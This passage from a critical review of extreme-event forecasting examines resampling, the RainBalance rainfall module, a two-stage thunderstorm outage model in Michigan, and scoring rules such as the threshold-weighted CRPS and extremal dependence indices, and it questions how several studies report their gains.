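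Ranks also don't show how large the gains were. Part of the gain probably comes from scoring with a fixed threshold, because a forecast gets credit only if it is itself in the extreme range, which flattened forecasts seldom reach. Oliveira and colleagues did not try stretching the untreated forecasts or lowering the level at which a forecast counted as extreme. They found that heavier resampling tended to raise recall and lower precision, as lowering the threshold would.

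### Judging forecasts only on the extremes

In *Extreme value forecasting using relevance-based data augmentation with deep learning models*, Hua, Ahluwalia and Chandra (2025) tested two forms of SMOTE and two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to invent cases and another to tell them from real ones. The researchers measured error over all values and over the most extreme 5%. In their results, resampling did not consistently beat no resampling on both measures, although they conclude that it did.

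| Test error | No resampling | Best of 12 resampled versions | Resampled versions that beat no resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| London bike hire, extreme 5% | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0 |
| London bike hire, all values | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0 |
| South Pacific cyclone winds, extreme 5% | 0.085 | 0.075 | 3 |
| South Pacific cyclone winds, all values | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0 |

Most of the resampled versions did have lower errors for extremes on the training data, so some had probably overfitted. With the most effective GAN for bike hire, the error for extremes fell from 0.105 to 0.059 in training but rose from 0.101 to 0.110 in testing.

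A further experiment on more data sets was more favourable to SMOTE. On the Lorenz system, a set of equations that produces chaotic but noise-free data, SMOTE lowered one network's average error on the most extreme 1% from 0.028 to 0.012 but raised its overall error from 0.023 to 0.027. The errors on the Lorenz data varied so much between runs that the improvement is uncertain. For cyclone winds, a variant of SMOTE lowered another network's error on the extremes from 0.078 to 0.063 but raised its overall error from 0.071 to 0.081.

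Hua and colleagues point out that an average over all values can hide poor forecasts of the peaks. But an average over the peaks alone is worse, because it leaves out every false alarm. Lerch and colleagues described this problem in 2017 and called it the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose each day has a 5% chance of a 50 mm storm and is otherwise dry. One forecaster predicts 50 mm every day, and another always predicts the average, 2.5 mm. On storm days, the first is exactly right and the second is 47.5 mm too low. An evaluation that uses only storm days therefore favors the first forecaster, even though its mean squared error over all days is 2,375, compared with 119 for the second.

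Scoring probability forecasts only on days when a storm occurred also rewards exaggeration. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score is proper when applied to every case. If a judge applies it only to days when a storm occurred, forecasters do best by forecasting a storm with certainty every day, whatever the evidence.

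Choosing cases by their outcome distorts the evaluation of a forecast. An evaluator can safely choose them by conditions known beforehand, such as humid air and falling pressure, because those cases include days when no storm came. Large-event recall has the same problem because it covers only cases in which a large event occurred. A forecast that always predicts a large event has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without a count of false alarms.

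### Two imbalances in hourly rainfall

Moist air slows signals from navigation satellites, so a ground receiver can measure the water vapour above it. *RainBalance* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses these measurements, along with past rainfall, temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, to forecast rain at a single station over the next few hours.

They distinguish two imbalances, one between dry and wet hours and one between lighter and extreme rain. At one Japanese station, 80.8% of hours were dry, or about four for each wet hour. Only 6.6% of the wet hours had at least 8 mm of rain, their threshold for extreme rain, so there were 14 hours of lighter rain for each extreme one. Extreme hours were therefore 1.3% of the total. A model that learns to separate wet hours from dry ones still has to deal with the second imbalance.

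They argue that resampling misses a deeper problem, which is that identical outcomes can follow very different weather. An hour with no rain may have a clear sky or may come just before a storm. RainBalance is a module that other forecasting networks can use to separate such cases. It works in three steps:

1. It compares each time step with six learned weather types and gives it a probability of belonging to each.
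2. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a smooth space and reconstructs them, turns these into a new set of probabilities.
3. The module averages the weather types using the new probabilities and adds the result to the forecasting network's internal representation of the data.

Training still minimises squared error, along with penalties that shape the weather types and the compressed space, so the final forecast is still an estimate of the average outcome. The module can raise the forecast peaks only by helping the network identify conditions that lead to heavy rain.

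The researchers added it to four networks at four stations. It lowered the squared error in 48 of 56 comparisons and the absolute error in 52. They tested extreme rain separately, using one network and data recorded every 15 minutes at a station in Wuhan, China.

| Time ahead | Squared error without the module | With it | Absolute error without the module | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 8.2 | 8.0 | 2.36 | 2.46 |
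| 2 hours | 16.4 | 11.6 | 3.41 | 2.63 |
| 2.5 hours | 22.4 | 14.6 | 4.10 | 2.70 |
| 3 hours | 24.5 | 23.6 | 4.33 | 3.84 |

The module probably did more than raise this network's rain forecasts in every period. Raising them all would also have improved the results on this test, which covers only periods of extreme rain, but would be unlikely to reduce the error over all periods. Over all periods at the same station, the module lowered the network's squared error by 15% at two hours and 25% at two and a half hours.

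It is less clear that the improvement comes from treating the imbalance. In one check, Zhang and colleagues replaced the probabilities of the weather types with equal ones, so that they carried no information. With this change, the module still achieved about three-quarters of the original module's reduction in squared error at one hour, slightly more than the original reduction at two hours, and 87% of it at three. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the network extra layers.

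They also compared RainBalance with a loss function that heavily penalises underestimates of extreme values. Training with that loss gave a squared error several times higher than RainBalance's at most stations and horizons, which they attribute to unstable training. But a method designed to avoid low forecasts should be expected to have a higher average error, and they did not report how it performed on extreme rain. They also did not compare RainBalance with resampling or measure recall.

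### Hourly and daily data

Averaging over longer time steps can hide a peak before any model uses the data, so Zhang and colleagues tested extreme rain only at the one station of their four with 15-minute data. They also conclude that RainBalance helps more when time steps are shorter. However, this conclusion relies on that one station, which also differed from the others in climate and in how far ahead the networks had to forecast.

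Laimighofer, Bachler and Laaha (2025), in *What should we actually regionalize?*, make a more direct comparison, though for droughts instead of floods. They predicted low river flows in the United States at places treated as having no gauge. Some models predicted summary figures directly, such as the average annual minimum. Others predicted flow over shorter periods, down to a single day, and the researchers calculated the same figures from those predictions. Finer time steps gave more accurate predictions.

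The daily model also needed a loss function that penalised errors in one direction more than the other, to focus training on low flows. Laimighofer and colleagues call this kind of tailoring essential for more accurate results. Finer data kept the extremes in the record, but a model trained in the ordinary way would still have made predictions too close to the average.

Neither study measured large-event recall at different time steps, so neither shows how hourly data affects the detection of floods or cloudbursts. As with the monthly and yearly forecasts of leadership changes, a fair test would score an hourly and a daily model on the same question, such as whether the river will exceed a given level at any time tomorrow. It would also compare them at the same number of false alarms.

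### Power cuts in Michigan

Thunderstorms are harder to plan for than hurricanes because they develop quickly and most do no damage to the power grid. *Early-Warning of Thunderstorm-Driven Power Outages with a Two-Stage Machine Learning Model* (Stanishevska, 2025) describes a system that forecasts power cuts in Michigan 48 hours ahead, using public weather data from 75 airport stations. Stanishevska trained it on June to August 2021 and tested it on the same months of 2022. A large event is one in which at least 50,000 customers across the state are without power at the same time.

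Several data preparation steps preserve the peaks. The system keeps the maximum wind speed and the mean temperature for each hour. It restores the nearest recorded extreme where interpolation between weather stations has smoothed away an unusually strong wind. The outage records cover 83 counties at 15-minute intervals. For each hour, Stanishevska used the 15-minute reading with the highest statewide total. Using the reading at the end of each hour gave similar average errors but missed brief crossings of the 50,000 threshold. Adding up each county's hourly maximum would have inflated the total, because the counties may have peaked at different times.

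The first stage is a logistic regression that identifies county-hours (one county in one hour) in which the number of customers without power is above the county's own 90th percentile, a much lower threshold than for a statewide event. The training data contained 68,755 county-hours, 6.7% of them events. Stanishevska kept the non-events within 48-hour windows around groups of at least three events and dropped most of those outside, which left 9,918 county-hours, 34% of them events. The number of events also fell, from 4,626 to 3,375, probably because isolated events did not qualify for a window.

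This preserves the build-up to each storm and the recovery after it. Oliveira and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule, favoring ordinary cases far from extreme ones. Because the non-events were not dropped at random, the inverse formula cannot restore the probabilities. Stanishevska also added class weighting and raised the decision threshold to 0.70.

In the second stage, a neural network estimates how many customers will lose power, using only the county-hours that the classifier passes on. Li and colleagues warn that such systems are fragile because everything depends on the classifier. The classifier here was weak, with an AUC that fell from 0.74 on the training data to 0.56 on the test data. It passed on 47% of the test county-hours, including 57% of the events, while a random 47% would have included about 47% of the events. As a result, 1,362 of the 3,152 events never reached the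 second stage.

The second stage adds to the flattening because it minimises squared error on the logarithm of the number of customers without power. Suppose 1,000 customers lose power in each of nine similar hours and 100,000 in a tenth. The average is 10,900, but a model trained on the logarithm would forecast only about 1,600.

Stanishevska scored whole events, as Singh did with share prices. She smoothed the statewide series, joined periods above 50,000 that were no more than 24 hours apart, and used the time of each event's peak as the time of the event. A forecast event counted as a hit if its peak was close enough in time to the peak of a real event. The summer of 2022 had four real events. The two-stage system forecast five, and a similar network without the first stage forecast three.

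| Allowed error in timing | Two-stage: hits | Two-stage: false alarms | One-stage: hits | One-stage: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12 or 24 hours | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 36 hours | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 48 hours | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

(The published table gives no hits for the two-stage system at six hours, but its misses and percentages imply one.)

The two-stage system caught one more event than the one-stage network at every tolerance, with one more false alarm. With only four events, this is almost no evidence of a difference. When Stanishevska resampled the test period in one-week blocks, the 95% intervals for recall at 48 hours ran from 0 to 100%. The one-stage network might also have caught another event if the alarm threshold had been a forecast of 40,000 customers instead of 50,000.

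A tolerance of 48 hours is generous for a forecast made 48 hours ahead, because if the real peak comes two days before the forecast one, the system issues its warning just as the outage peaks. Five alarms with windows of two days on either side also cover up to 20 of the 92 days, so alarms placed at random would catch nearly one of the four events on average. The system did better by catching three, but only one of those hits was within a day of the real peak, which is about what one could expect from luck and some knowledge of the weather.

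The two-stage system was less accurate on average, with a mean absolute error of 606 customers, compared with 372 for the one-stage network. Its error was 2.3% lower than the one-stage network's in the hours when at least 50,000 customers were cut off, but 4% higher within 48 hours of those peaks. A system that tended to forecast larger numbers could produce the same pattern. At the peaks, both models' errors were more than 12 times the average change from one day to the next, so neither model's forecasts came close to the size of the events.

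Even the number of real events is uncertain. Where official incident reports give a figure, it typically differs from the outage records by 10% to 30%, which can move a storm across the 50,000 threshold. Stanishevska did not test the two-stage system without undersampling, so the experiment doesn't show what undersampling contributed.

### Scores that keep every case

Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that emphasise large values without discarding any cases. The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score, which the conflict forecasters used, is

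$$\text{twCRPS} = \int_r^\infty \big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\big)^2\,dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of at most $x$ millimetres, $y$ is the amount that fell and $r$ is the size threshold. The only change is that the integral starts at $r$. A forecaster who confuses 1 mm with 3 mm loses nothing if $r$ is 20 mm, but a false forecast of 50 mm is costly. The score remains proper, although it ignores how a forecaster distributes the probability below $r$.

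The table applies it to the example with a 5% daily chance of a 50 mm storm, using $r = 20$ mm. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast every day | Average over storm days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm for certain | 0 | 28.5 |
| 5% chance of 50 mm | 27.1 | 1.43 |
| Dry for certain | 30 | 1.50 |

Over all days, the honest forecast scores best and the permanent alarm scores by far the worst. But the honest forecast scores only 5% better than "always dry". As with the conflict forecasts, small differences in this score may still matter.

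For a forecast of a single number, the score is the absolute error after replacing any forecast or outcome below $r$ with $r$. If $r$ is 8 mm, a forecast of 5 mm gets a score of 12 when 20 mm falls, and a forecast of 12 mm gets a score of 4 when 3 mm falls. Researchers who now report errors only for extreme hours could calculate this score from the same forecasts.

Extremal dependence indices deal with yes-or-no alarms. They address a different difficulty, which is that most scores shrink towards zero as events become rarer, even for a forecaster with real skill. If $R$ is recall and $F$ is now the false positive rate, the basic index is

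$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln R}{\ln F + \ln R}.$$

Random alarms have equal $R$ and $F$ and score zero. Suppose a forecaster gradually raises the size threshold, always issues as many alarms as there are events, and has a recall of $p^{0.2}$ when the base rate is $p$.

| Base rate | Recall | TSS | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.01% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001% | 6% | 0.06 | 0.67 |

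The TSS falls by more than four-fifths, while the EDI hardly changes. Both scores are informative, because at a base rate of 0.01% the forecaster catches nearly 1,600 times as many events as random alarms would but still misses 84% of them. Those misses are what matter to the people flooded. The EDI reflects how quickly recall falls as events become rarer, so users should read it alongside recall.

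Finley's tornado forecasts have an EDI of 0.72. A symmetric version, which also includes the logarithms of $1-R$ and $1-F$, gives 0.75. Both indices can mislead when false alarms are very rare, because they approach 1 as $F$ approaches zero, even for a forecaster who catches one event in a hundred. Comparing forecasters who issue as many alarms as there are events avoids this problem.

### Cutting the base rate from 6.64% to 0.1%

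A score can also affect forecasts through the decision threshold that maximises it. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) tested how such thresholds change as events become rarer, using data on consumer loans instead of storms. A model forecast which borrowers would fall seriously behind on payments within two years, as 2,986 of the 45,000 in the test data did (6.64%). Nikolopoulos then removed these borrowers at random until only 42 were left among 42,014 others (0.1%), without changing any forecast. At each of five base rates, he found the threshold that maximised each score in 500 random resamples.

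He also proposed a new score,

$$M = \frac{R}{\alpha F + (1-\alpha)},$$

where $R$ is recall, $F$ is the false positive rate and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much false alarms matter. Balanced accuracy, also in the table, is the average of recall and the share of non-events without an alarm. It equals half of one plus the TSS, so it favours the same threshold as the TSS. Relative variation is the standard deviation of the threshold divided by its mean.

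| Score | Width of the range of best thresholds | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.55 (from 0.16 to 0.71) | 0.34 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.64 (from 0.07 to 0.71) | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.17 (from 0.02 to 0.19) | 0.26 |
| New score, $\alpha = 0.10$ | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| New score, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| New score, $\alpha = 0.50$ | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Nikolopoulos concludes that the new score is stable and that F1 and the Matthews correlation are not. The new score's thresholds did stay within a narrower absolute range, but they averaged only 1% to 4%, and relative to those averages they varied at least as much as the thresholds for F1. Relative variation matters because raising a threshold from 1% to 2% can change the number of alarms far more than raising it from 50% to 51%. Balanced accuracy, which ranks thresholds the same way as the TSS, had the lowest relative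 variation of all, so the TSS already provided most of the stability he was looking for.

Much of the result follows from the test's design, which removes defaults at random. Random removal leaves the expected recall and false positive rate unchanged at every threshold. Any score built only from those two rates should therefore keep the same best threshold, apart from chance variation, which is large with 42 defaults. F1 also depends on precision, which falls as defaults are removed, so its best threshold rises.

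The forecasts also became too high, because Nikolopoulos did not correct them for the missing defaults. If they were calibrated to begin with, then once one default in 71 remained, a forecast of 71% corresponded to a real risk of about 3%. If the forecasts had been corrected with the inverse formula, the best threshold for F1 would have fallen rather than risen as defaults became rarer.

Whether an alarm threshold should stay the same as events become rarer depends on the relative harm from misses and false alarms. If a missed default always costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, a forecaster with calibrated probabilities should raise an alarm at a risk of about 5%, however rare defaults are. Nikolopoulos instead assumes that the harm from a miss grows in proportion to the event's rarity. That may be true of some disasters, but the assumption has to be based on knowledge of the damage,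 as does the weight that the TSS places on misses.

The new score can also reward a permanent alarm, which has a recall and a false positive rate of 1 and so scores exactly 1 for every $\alpha$. Finley's forecasts score 0.61 when $\alpha$ is 0.10, 0.73 when it is 0.25 and 1.07 when it is 0.50. Predicting tornadoes everywhere in each twice-daily forecast would therefore have scored higher than Finley did at the two lower settings.
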